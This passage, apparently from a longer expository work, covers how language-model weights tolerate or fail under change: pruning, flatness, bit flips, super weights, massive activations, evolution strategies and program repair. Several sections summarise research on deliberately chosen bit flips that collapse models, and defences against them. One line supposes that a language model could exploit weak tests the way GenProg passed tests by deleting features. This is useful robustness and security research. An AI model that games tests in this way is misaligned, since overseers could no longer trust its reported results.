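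Another kind of redundancy occurs when several weights combine to have the effect of a single number. For any positive input, the four weights of the small network multiply the input by 0.6, since 1.0 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Changing the second-layer weights from 0.8 and −0.4 to 0.9 and −0.6 leaves every output the same, even though one of them has moved by 50%. Such a change is neutral in the strongest sense, like a code change that produces an equivalent variant of a program.

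*Pruning*, or setting weights to zero, tests redundancy directly. In 1990 Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla used the second-order expansion to choose which weights to delete. They estimated that deleting a weight w with curvature h raises the loss by ½hw², so the loss should rise little if the weight is small or the loss is flat in its direction.

Two changes can move a model equally far from its original behaviour but differ greatly in how much harm they do. Felicio compared two newer pruning methods on Gemma-3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. One removed the smallest weights, and the other, Wanda, also took into account the size of the numbers passing through each weight. She matched the two pruned models so that each had a KL divergence of 0.10 from the original on a set of school mathematics problems, and they changed nearly the same share of word choices. Removing the smallest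 weights lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8.

### Flatness depends on the units

A network is *flat* if its error rises little when its weights move a given distance, and *sharp* if the error rises a lot. Since the 1990s, some researchers have argued that flatness also explains why networks do well on examples they didn't train on. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised a serious objection, which the small network can illustrate.

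Multiply both first-layer weights by 10 and divide both second-layer weights by 10. The units now produce 20 and 10, and the output is 0.08 × 20 − 0.04 × 10 = 1.2, as before. The two versions give the same output for every input, because multiplying a number by 10 before or after ReLU makes no difference. But they respond differently to changes:

| | Original | Rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-layer weights | 1.0, 0.5 | 10, 5 |
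| Second-layer weights | 0.8, −0.4 | 0.08, −0.04 |
| Output for an input of 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Effect of adding 0.01 to the first output weight | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Effect of adding 0.01 to the first input weight | 0.016 | 0.0016 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 16.4 | about 1,000 |

The rescaled network is 61 times as sharp when measured by the trace, but it computes the same function and so does equally well on new examples. Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling such networks can make the largest curvature arbitrarily large. They also show that if flatness is defined as the volume of the region around a minimum in which the loss stays nearly constant, that volume is infinite for every minimum, so all networks are equally flat.

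One way to address this is to measure each change relative to the size of the weight. Adding 0.01 to the first output weight changes it by 1.25% in the original network but by 12.5% in the rescaled one. Raising the weight by 1% instead changes the output by 0.016 in both. Malinovskii and colleagues measure errors relative to the size of each layer's weights, which also removes the effect of this rescaling. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a measure designed to be unaffected by it.

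However, *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that one can also rescale a single unit. If only the first unit's weights change, to 10 and 0.08, the first layer becomes about nine times as large. Noise of 1% of the layer's size is then nine times as large for the second unit too, although its weight is still 0.5. Measuring each change relative to the individual weight would avoid this problem, but it would rule out any change to a weight of 0.

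Flatness doesn't fully explain why networks succeed on new examples, even if rescaled networks are artificial and ordinary training rarely produces anything so lopsided. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer networks and found cases where flatness guarantees good results on new examples, and others where some of the flattest networks do badly.

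Flatness is still meaningful for the narrower question of how well a network withstands damage, because the damage happens to the weights as they are stored. The rescaled network is more sensitive to noise of 0.01. But the objection makes it hard to compare different models. Chen and colleagues report that larger models have wider basins, and that a 32-billion-weight model's basin is nearly twice as wide as Qwen2.5-7B's. They measured width in absolute units, so part of the difference could come from the typical size of each model's weights.

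### Where smoothness ends

A language model's scores for possible next words change smoothly with its weights, but its choice of word can change abruptly. Models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest method, *greedy decoding*, the program picks the token with the highest score. If "small" scores 5.010 and "little" scores 5.000, lowering the first score by 0.006 and raising the second by 0.006 changes the choice. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) shows that if no score moves by more than ε, a gap of more than 2ε between the top two scores guarantees that the choice stays the same.

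The chosen token then becomes part of the input for the next step, so the rest of the text may also differ. After the first different token, the two runs have different inputs, which cause much of the later difference.

Felicio explains why word choices can change even when the loss barely does. Noise of size σ shifts the scores by an amount proportional to σ, so the share of word choices that change is also roughly proportional to σ. The KL divergence is proportional to σ². Reducing the noise tenfold therefore reduces the divergence a hundredfold, but the number of changed words only about tenfold. Across 802 altered copies of models, moving 1% of the probability from some tokens to others changed about 1% of the word choices.

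Her figures imply that rounding weights to 8 bits changes very roughly 0.7% to 1.4% of choices, depending on the kind of text. If these changes were independent, a text of 100 tokens would have a 25% to 50% chance of coming out identical. The changes tend to cluster, so the real chance is somewhat higher.

Much smaller disturbances can change the text a model produces. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) kept the weights the same and changed only how many inputs the computer processed together, which affects how it rounds intermediate results. With BF16, a 16-bit format, the first token changed in 2.1% of cases, and by the 20th token 25% of the runs were on different tokens. With 32-bit numbers, no text changed. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports a similar effect. When a model checked four tokens at a time instead of producing one at a time, 90 of 150 texts differed within 128 tokens.

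Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Between 49% and 100% of the generated texts differed, depending on the model and the task. For a model with 1.1 billion weights, 59 of 100 answers to mathematics problems diverged. In 30 of those 59, the top two scores were tied in BF16 at the point where the answers diverged. In the answers that stayed the same, the median gap between the top two scores was about 5.9.

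Different text often means the same thing. When Du and colleagues gave a 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 a set of programming tasks, only 26.2% of its answers were identical in the two formats, but 97.6% had the same test result. Results changed more often in mathematics, where 19% of the same model's answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

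## When does a small change to the weights ruin a network?

Large networks tolerate small changes to their weights because their outputs vary smoothly with the weights' values. But a computer stores each weight as bits, and flipping one bit can change the weight's value by anything from less than 1% to a factor of about 10³⁸.

### The bits of one weight

Language models often use the BF16 format, which divides 16 bits into one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If s, E and F are the whole numbers that these three groups represent, the value of an ordinary number is

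(−1)^s × (1 + F/128) × 2^(E − 127).

The number 0.5 has s = 0, E = 126 and F = 0. These are some of the values that one flip can turn it into:

| Bit that flips | New value |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

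The highest exponent bit is an extreme case of Dijkstra's heavy bits. Of the 16 bits, it is the only one that makes this weight huge when flipped. The other 15 flips leave the weight between −0.5 and 1, and four of them shrink it to less than 0.01, which is almost the same as deleting it.

Models with 8-bit weights usually store each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiply it by a scale that many weights share. If the stored number is 3, flipping its lowest bit gives 2 and flipping its highest gives −125. A flip can change the stored number by at most 128, which after scaling is roughly the size of the largest weight that shares the scale. It therefore can't produce an enormous value, but it can still ruin a model.

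### Millions of random flips

Cosmic radiation and unstable voltage can flip bits at random. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, simulated such faults in OPT-125M, a small language model from 2022 with about 125 million weights. They stored the weights of its main layers in 8 bits and flipped each bit with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 200,000 flips per trial. The model collapsed, which they defined as a perplexity above 100, in 26 of 500 trials, and its perplexity reached 6,442 in the worst one. It stayed close to normal in most of the others.

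Liu and Chen traced some of the collapses to a single flipped bit that ruined the model even when every other bit was correct. They call such a bit a *single point of failure*.

The 5.2% collapse rate gives a rough estimate of how rare these bits are. If a single fatal bit caused each collapse, about 180 of the 680 million bits that could flip would be fatal. A single random flip would then ruin the model about once in four million times. The true number of fatal bits is lower if some collapses needed several flips together.

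Liu and Chen repeated the experiment on larger models, running 1,000 trials on each. The last number in each model's name gives the model's approximate size in billions of weights.

| Model | Random flips per trial | Trials that collapsed | Highest perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 2 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 |
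| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | about 32,500 |

The test flips one bit in every 3,300, far more than functioning computer memory normally would, and on average these models tolerate it well. But size alone doesn't protect them. The two largest models had almost the same number of bits flipped, but one collapsed 34 times as often as the other.

In OPT-125M, the fatal flips that Liu and Chen traced all hit weights that multiply the same unusually large number. Networks pass lists of numbers, called *activations*, from layer to layer, and each position in the list is a *channel*. One channel reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. Changing a weight by 0.1 therefore shifts the result by about 0.6 if the weight multiplies that channel, but usually by at most 0.02 if it multiplies a neighbour.

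### What one chosen flip can do

Liu and Chen also flipped bits they had chosen to cause damage. All eight models they tested exceeded a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. One of them was Qwen2.5-7B, which had survived more than 15 million random flips in 966 of 1,000 trials.

Flipping a single bit can be enough to ruin a network. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights in BF16, and in each model one flip reduced the MMLU score to 0%. Random guessing would score far higher, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. For each model, the paper found between 8 and 53 different bits that could individually push the score below the guessing level, and larger models didn't consistently have fewer of them.

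The changed weight always stayed between the smallest and largest weights already in its layer, so extreme values alone can't explain the collapses. The number of flips is a poor predictor of the damage. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 500 sign-bit flips left a model with 1.8 billion weights at 94% accuracy in classifying reviews as positive or negative. They reduced the same model's accuracy to 0% with one flip.

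These are best-case results for an attacker, since Guo and colleagues report the most damaging of three runs, each scored on 100 examples. But in Llama-3.1-8B, a bit flip chosen using MMLU also reduced accuracy on other tests, from 89% to 0% on the review test and from 79% to 32% on a set of easy science questions.

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, give a better idea of how much the results vary. They took 64 candidate bits from each of five selection methods, flipped them one at a time in 8-bit weights, and restored the model after each test. The table totals their results for each model's 320 candidates, though some bits may be counted twice. Accuracy losses are relative to the model's original MMLU score.

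| Model | Lost under 10% of its accuracy | Lost 10% to 50% | Lost 50% or more | Perplexity of 1,000 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 235 | 83 | 2 | 69 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 315 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 197 | 3 | 120 | 58 |

Most of these flips had little effect, even though every method was designed to find damaging ones. The accuracy columns understate the damage to Llama-2-7B. It started at 47.1%, so even a fall to guessing level would be a relative drop of only 47%. Its perplexity shows that 69 of the flips ruined its ability to predict text.

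Some flips made a model give the same output, often just a new line, to more than half of the questions. The flips also damaged models that answer questions about pictures and contain one of these three language models. Wang and colleagues flipped the bits at the same positions in those models without searching again. With the most damaging selection method, all 64 flips reduced the accuracy of the picture models based on Llama-2-7B by at least half.

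### Super weights

Redundancy protects a network only if many weights share the work. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that a few weights in some models do far more than their share. They set one weight in Llama-7B to zero and compared the result with setting 7,000 other very large weights to zero, some of them larger than that one:

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity |
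| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| One super weight becomes 0 | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights become 0 | 69.2% | 6.08 |

They call such a weight a *super weight*. Most of the models they examined had no more than three, and none had more than six. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the super weight set to zero, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Zero is an ordinary value for a weight, so this is another case where a network collapsed without a weight being set to an extreme value.

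Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect in five models. In OLMo-7B, zeroing two weights raised the perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. Zeroing the two largest weights in each of five other models had no measurable effect. This second result only shows that size is a bad way to identify super weights. It doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that super weights aren't universal, because Yu and colleagues identified theirs by their effect on activations, and nobody applied that test to the five unaffected models.

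Subramanian and colleagues also found that fine-tuning only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B reduced its accuracy on science questions from 60.7% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy to 64.2%, although they ran this comparison only once. They attribute the failure to super weights, but Yu and colleagues had listed only two in that model, so most of the 100 must have been other large weights. The result still suggests that changing a few large weights without adjusting the weights around them can do serious harm.

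### One number that affects all the others

Super weights matter largely because they produce *massive activations*, which *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had described earlier that year. In Llama-2-7B, the largest activations exceed 2,000, while the median size is about 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations a layer produced for a short text were massive. Setting those four to zero reduced the model's average test accuracy from 69% to 37%, whereas zeroing four activations of typical size had no effect.

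Replacing the massive activations with their average values also did no harm. These activations barely depend on the text, so the model seems to use them as built-in constants.

*Normalisation* helps explain why losing a constant is so destructive. Before a layer uses a token's numbers, most language models divide them all by their root mean square (the square root of the average of their squares). Suppose a token has 4,096 numbers, one of size 2,000 and the rest of size 0.5. The root mean square is about 31, so the ordinary numbers shrink to 0.016. If the large number disappears, the root mean square falls to 0.5 and the ordinary numbers become 1, more than 60 times as large as those the next layer received in training. The other tokens draw heavily on the tokens with massive activations, so the error spreads to the whole text.

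A massive activation resembles shared state in a program, because thousands of undamaged weights give wrong results when the constant they rely on is missing.

The massive activation accounts for only part of a super weight's importance. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B but restored the massive activation, average accuracy rose only to 50.1%, recovering about two-fifths of the loss.

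*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how a network produces such large numbers from moderate ones. In each of six models, a single input channel to one early layer determines whether a massive activation appears. In Llama-3.2-1B, that channel has a value of about 8.8 when it triggers a massive activation, which reaches about 400. The layer computes two sums from the same inputs and multiplies them together, so the output grows with the square of a large input. When Mao and colleagues fed the layer random numbers, massive activations appeared if the largest number was in this channel, but not if it was in either of two other channels.

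The reason training creates this arrangement is less clear. Sun and colleagues think models need constants for *attention*, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens, and have to build them out of ordinary activations. When they trained GPT-2 with these constants supplied, massive activations didn't develop. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that massive activations grow during training at about the same time as models become more resistant to disturbances in their inputs. If one causes the other, the same process that makes models more tolerant of changes to their inputs may also make them less tolerant of changes to their weights.

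### Not every model is this fragile

Large networks don't have to depend on massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set them to zero in many models and measured the perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
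| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Owen and colleagues found no reliable sign that distinguishes the fragile models from the others. They found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, the successor to one of the worst affected models. Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B behave very differently even though they come from the same family.

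Evidence is thinner for *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal in such models. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for individual super weights in several of these models. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when he zeroed the candidate weights. He suspects that computation is spread more evenly in the others because of how they were trained, but he did not test this.

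### Protections and their cost

Liu and Chen's protection spreads large activations over many channels. In the simplest case, it replaces two activations a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and changes the weights to match so that the layer's output stays the same apart from rounding. An activation of 6 next to a 0 becomes two activations of about 4.2. If the 6 is spread evenly over 1,024 channels, it contributes about 0.19 to each, so no single weight multiplies an extreme number.

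They compared this method with three others. FaR rewires vulnerable connections, RADAR switches off groups of weights that look corrupted, and QuaRot is a similar rotation designed for storing weights in fewer bits.

| Protection | Collapses of Qwen2.5-7B in 1,000 random trials | Chosen flips needed to pass a perplexity of 100, across eight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34 | 2 to 18 |
| FaR | 0 | at most 46 |
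| RADAR | 1,000 | at most 100 |
| QuaRot | 0 | 40 to more than 100 |
| Liu and Chen's rotation | 0 | 79 to more than 100 |

RADAR's result reflects the test's error rate more than the quality of the method. RADAR checks weights in groups of 512, and at this error rate about 70% of the groups contain at least one flip, so it would have to switch off most of the model.

Models with the rotation also never collapsed in the three smaller random tests, but this is weak evidence because the unprotected models collapsed only once or twice. Even for Qwen2.5-7B, where the improvement is clear, 0 collapses in 1,000 is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to about 0.3%. QuaRot did nearly as well on most models, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from spreading the activations at all rather than from Liu and Chen's particular method.

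The rotation adds between 0.1% and 0.6% to the storage for the protected weights. On four models, it made reading the prompt 5.2% to 14.1% slower and producing each new token 0.5% to 9.8% slower. The rotation does not protect every number in the model. Liu and Chen never flipped bits in the normalisation weights, the shared scales, the table that turns tokens into numbers, or the data that the protection stores.

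Keeping spare copies of the super weights would take almost no memory, since there are so few, but it would leave other critical bits unprotected. Guo and colleagues excluded the component of Llama-3.1-8B that held many of the critical bits, and still found 18 single-bit flips elsewhere that each reduced its accuracy to near zero.

A more thorough solution would be to train networks that don't concentrate so much importance in one place. Explicit constants did this in GPT-2, but Owen and colleagues found that they don't work for every model. In a Llama model with a billion weights, combining the constants with a method that rescales the weights during training reduced massive activations without hurting test performance. Neither group measured whether its models survived bit flips better. Wang and colleagues suspect that Gemma-2-2B resisted single flips better than Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B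 because its activations are less extreme. Owen and colleagues' results fit that explanation, since zeroing massive activations did much less damage to Gemma-2-2B than to Llama-2-7B or a later version of Mistral-7B. However, three models are too few to settle the question.

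## Which of the two can be improved by trying small changes?

Bit flips usually harm a network because they aren't chosen to improve it. Training also changes the weights by small amounts, but it can turn random numbers into a working model because gradient descent calculates which direction to move each weight. Friedberg's learning machine lacked this information.

### A separate signal for every weight

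The network with four weights described earlier gives 1.2 for an input of 2. Suppose the correct output is 1.0 and the loss is the squared error, which is 0.04. The slope of the loss for each weight is then 2 × 0.2 times the derivative of the output. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope, here by 0.02 times the slope:

| Weight | Derivative of the output | Slope of the loss | New weight |
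| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.987 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.32 | 0.506 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.784 |
| −0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | −0.408 |

The output falls to 1.135 and the loss to 0.018. From a single example, we can calculate how much each weight contributed to the error and see that the second weight has to rise while the others fall.

Finding these slopes for all the weights takes about twice as much computation as running the network once, by the standard estimate that Gan and Isola use. Testing a billion weights one at a time instead would take a billion runs.

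A program gives no such signal, because an operator like "greater than" can't be changed by a small amount. The constant in the stopping rule can, but moving it from 50 to 50.001 changes no answer on whole-number inputs, so the number of mistakes stays the same. Networks have the same problem if the designer counts only right and wrong answers, which is why training uses a loss that depends smoothly on the scores behind the answers.

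Language models often have to learn from marks that aren't smooth. A model may write hundreds of tokens to solve a mathematics problem and get one mark at the end. *Reinforcement learning* deals with this by having the model write many answers and making the tokens in the better ones more likely. In its simplest form, it credits every token in a successful answer, whether or not the token helped, much as Friedberg's scheme credited every instruction in a successful program. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives this difficulty as one reason to look for other methods.

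### Thirty random changes at a time

An *evolution strategy* improves a network without calculating any slopes. The version that Qiu and colleagues used on language models repeats four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise ε to all the weights of each.
2. Score each copy on the task.
3. Convert each score to Z, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average.
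4. Move the original weights by α × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z₃₀ε₃₀)/30, where α sets the size of the step.

The method moves the weights in the direction of the noise added to copies that scored above average, and away from the noise added to the rest. It changes all the weights at once, so it isn't limited to steps along one axis, as Bremermann's search was.

Qiu and colleagues tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Gan and Isola later ran the same comparison. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with the better of two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, in each case:

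| Model | Reinforcement learning (Qiu and colleagues) | Evolution strategy (Qiu and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning (Gan and Isola) | Evolution strategy (Gan and Isola) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 14.4 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 37.3 | 27.5 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 60.5 | 35.3 | 55.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.3 | 61.2 | 10.0 | 60.3 |

The evolution strategy's scores differ by at most seven points between the two papers, but the reinforcement-learning scores differ far more, so the size of the evolution strategy's lead is uncertain. Qiu and colleagues say their method gets the smallest model to reason when reinforcement learning can't, but in the later comparison the two methods score about the same on that model. Gan worked on both papers, so the papers aren't fully independent.

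It seems surprising that 30 copies are enough to improve billions of weights, when earlier work used 10,000 or more copies on far smaller networks. Qiu and colleagues leave this as an open question. The second-order expansion from earlier gives part of the answer. If the slope of the loss has length G and the trace of the Hessian is T, noise of size σ changes the loss by about

σGz + ½σ²T,

where z is a random number from a standard bell curve. The first term is as likely to help as to harm. The second is the average damage from curvature. The change helps if z is below −σT/(2G), and the number of weights matters only through T and G.

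If T = 1,600, the value estimated earlier for GPT-2, and G = 1, noise of 0.0001 improves the loss 47% of the time, noise of 0.001 about 21% of the time, and noise of 0.005 about once in 30,000 tries. If G is zero, as it is at a minimum, random changes increase the loss on average. Whether a random change is likely to help therefore depends mostly on whether the loss for the task in question still has a slope at the model's current weights.

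### How many neighbours of a trained model are better?

Gan and Isola measured how often random changes help, using the solution density mentioned earlier. For a model with weights θ and a score s(θ), it is

δ(m) = the probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m,

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 in every weight and m is the required improvement.

Gan and Isola tested versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all 500 random changes lowered the smallest model's score, but 64% left the largest model's score the same or higher. On Countdown, that share rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest. The share also rose with model size when they counted only gains of at least five percentage points.

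Part of this rise probably reflects how much noise each model can tolerate. Chen and colleagues found that larger models have wider basins, and that noise of 0.005 roughly halved the coding score of Qwen2.5-7B. If the noise wrecks a small model, the experiment can't show whether better versions lie closer to it. Gan and Isola found some that do by using noise of 0.001 to 0.003, and combining the best copies raised the smallest model's GSM8K score from 39.9% to 54.1%.

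To measure how specialised the improvements are, Gan and Isola ranked 500 changes by their effect on each of seven tasks, then calculated 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings. A value of 0 means that the changes rank in the same order on every task, and 1 means that a change's rank on one task doesn't help predict its rank on another. The value rose with model size, but measurement error could also raise it, because chance differences in test scores make the rankings less correlated.

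A made-up model with a single weight w shows why small changes that improve a single task might be common. Suppose the loss on one task is (w − 1)² and the loss on another is (w + 1)². Training on both leads to w = 0, where each loss is 1 and the total is smallest. Moving w to 0.1 lowers the first loss to 0.81 and raises the second to 1.21. After training, every small change helps one task and hurts the other. Gan and Isola similarly suggest that a trained model can be at a minimum for its training data as a whole but not for any particular task.

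### Choosing from 5,000 guesses

To test whether these neighbours are useful, Gan and Isola made 5,000 copies of a model, changed each one at random, scored each on 200 training examples, and kept the best 50. These 50 then answered new questions by majority vote. No copy depended on another, so all 5,000 could run at the same time.

They gave the rival methods the same amount of computation for training. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on two mathematics tasks, on putting the sentences of a story in order, and on classifying chemical reactions:

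| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | Story order | Chemistry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 10.0% | 79.8% | 54.7% | 38.5% |
| Original model, with voting | 12.8% | 82.5% | 57.3% | 43.2% |
| GRPO | 32.6% | 83.2% | 56.3% | 49.7% |
| Evolution strategy | 55.6% | 85.8% | 64.5% | 52.9% |
| Best 50 of 5,000 guesses, with voting | 58.4% | 87.1% | 56.5% | 42.3% |
| Evolution strategy, with voting | 61.9% | 87.9% | 55.0% | 39.8% |

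Random guessing did very well on Countdown, where voting alone hardly helped. On the last two tasks it did slightly worse than the original model with voting, so the random changes seem to have added nothing there. Using only the best copy worked much less well than using 50. Gan and Isola avoided the need to run 50 copies by training a single model on the copies' answers. This model kept most of the gain, scoring 84.3% on GSM8K.

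Some of the gain comes from better formatting, because GSM8K's strict checker rejects a correct number in the wrong place. In Gan and Isola's breakdown of one result for Qwen2.5-3B, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from questions the original model had solved but formatted incorrectly, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. Formatting therefore accounted for about three-fifths of the improvement. The original model must have scored only about 56% in this analysis, compared with 79.8% in the table, so the two evaluations probably differed in how strictly they checked format.

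The method also depends on earlier training. It scored close to zero on networks of every size when their weights were random, and it did not improve a version of GPT-2 with about 100 million weights.

Gan and Isola reproduced the pattern in a small network that continues curves. When the network was untrained, random changes to its weights hardly altered the shapes it drew. After it was trained on a mixture of waves, straight lines and other curves, random changes produced many different continuations, some close to the correct one. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect at continuing them, so changes couldn't improve it. Nearby weights that work better seem to require varied training, at least in this small network. Gan and Isola don't claim to know exactly what produces them in language models.

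### Skills that need only a push

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, argues that a trained model already has many specialised skills and that fine-tuning mostly selects one of them.

As evidence, the paper replaces fine-tuning with a far simpler change. It adds one list of numbers to the activations after each layer, and the list is the same for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weights, reached 74.5%. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the lists contain about 40,000 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

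The part of LoRA's effect that is the same for every input can't do different calculations for different questions, so the original model must be doing them. This part worked less well alone where the model had no suitable skill to draw on. When the researchers taught models arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher, it preserved 74% of the gain, compared with 92% for simple operations such as repeating the last word.

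The paper also followed a model with 7 billion weights through its training. After 9 billion tokens, a push raised its accuracy at classifying texts from 57% to 86%. On science questions, a push did no better than always giving the most common answer until the model had trained on more than 100 billion tokens. The same was true of LoRA, which fine-tunes with gradients, because the model did not yet have a skill for either method to bring out.

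According to Gröger and colleagues, random changes find improved models when many different changes to the weights produce the same skill. They repeated Gan and Isola's search on a smaller scale, trying 300 changes per model and testing the best 20 copies on new questions. On GSM8K, they found improved copies of 12 of the 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the selected 20 were still better than the original. The scores used to select copies were noisy, so some copies were chosen because they had scored well by luck.

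Across the nine behaviours tested, the search succeeded more often where the range of effective pushes was wide. It succeeded in none of the cases in the narrowest quarter and in 17% of those in the widest. This supports the explanation but leaves it incomplete. A trained push typically keeps half its effect when rotated by up to 50 degrees, whereas random LoRA changes point about 86 degrees away from it. Random changes therefore rarely reproduce the whole push. They more likely contain a small part of it, which would be enough for a slight improvement if performance rises gradually as the push gets stronger.

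### Repairing programs at random

Programs have no gradient to follow, but random edits can still improve them if tests can detect the improvement. In 2009 Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues presented a repair method, later called GenProg, that starts with a C program and a test it fails. The method edits mostly the code that the failing test runs, deleting statements or inserting copies of statements from elsewhere in the program. It keeps the variants that pass more tests and combines them.

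In 2012 the group reported repairs for 55 of 105 real bugs, at a cost of about $8 each. But when Zichao Qi, Martin Rinard and colleagues examined the repairs in 2015, they judged that only two of the 105 bugs had been repaired correctly. The search only required a program to pass the tests, and many of the other repairs did so by removing the feature that the failing test used.

It is also doubtful that the evolutionary part helped much. In 2014 Yuhua Qi and colleagues replaced it with random search and found a repair in fewer attempts for 23 of 24 bugs. Friedberg's machine had also done worse than random search. A partly repaired program usually fails the same test as the original, so the test results give little basis for selecting it over the original.

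About one in 270 of Schulte and colleagues' neutral variants fixed a planted bug, which gives a rough idea of how rare such repairs are. That is far below 64%, but the two figures measure different things, because a repair had to make one particular test pass, while a changed network only had to match its previous average over many questions.

### When a language model writes the edits

Searches over programs could achieve more once language models began proposing the changes. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps a collection of programs and their scores. It shows some of the better ones to a language model and asks for a modification. It then runs the new program and adds it to the collection if it scores well enough. Qiu and colleagues list it among systems that use language models as "evolutionary operators", in place of the random mutation used in older systems.

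AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous method, based on Volker Strassen's work from 1969, needs 49. Later systems have needed fewer attempts. Sakana AI reported that its ShinkaEvolve, also from 2025, found a record arrangement of 26 circles in a square after about 150 candidate programs. Friedberg's machine failed several hundred thousand times before it solved a task with two bits.

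Unlike random edits, the edits in these systems are informed, because the language model has learned from a great deal of code what usually works and can read what the program is meant to do. They are also often large, and a single edit can replace a whole function or change several distant lines together.

An editor that reads the code can get directly past a point where random search stagnates. In the earlier example, the instructions that save and fetch a number must both switch from place X to place Y. A random search is unlikely to make both changes at once, but the editor can see that the two instructions refer to the same place and change both.

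Such a search takes large steps and the language model chooses where to go next, so it is no longer what Minsky meant by hill-climbing. His "heuristic connection" between promising programs now comes from the model instead of from the number of instructions that differ. The search still needs a reliable automatic score, and AlphaEvolve's successes are in areas that have one, such as the number of multiplications or the running time. A language model can exploit a weak test as GenProg did, perhaps more skilfully.

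### Can a program have a slope?

Another approach is to replace each choice in a program with a set of probabilities, which can change smoothly, as a network's weights do. Suppose the comparison in the stopping rule is "greater than" with probability p and "less than" otherwise. For an input of 60, which should stop the program, the probability of the right answer is p. Gradient descent can therefore improve the program by raising p.

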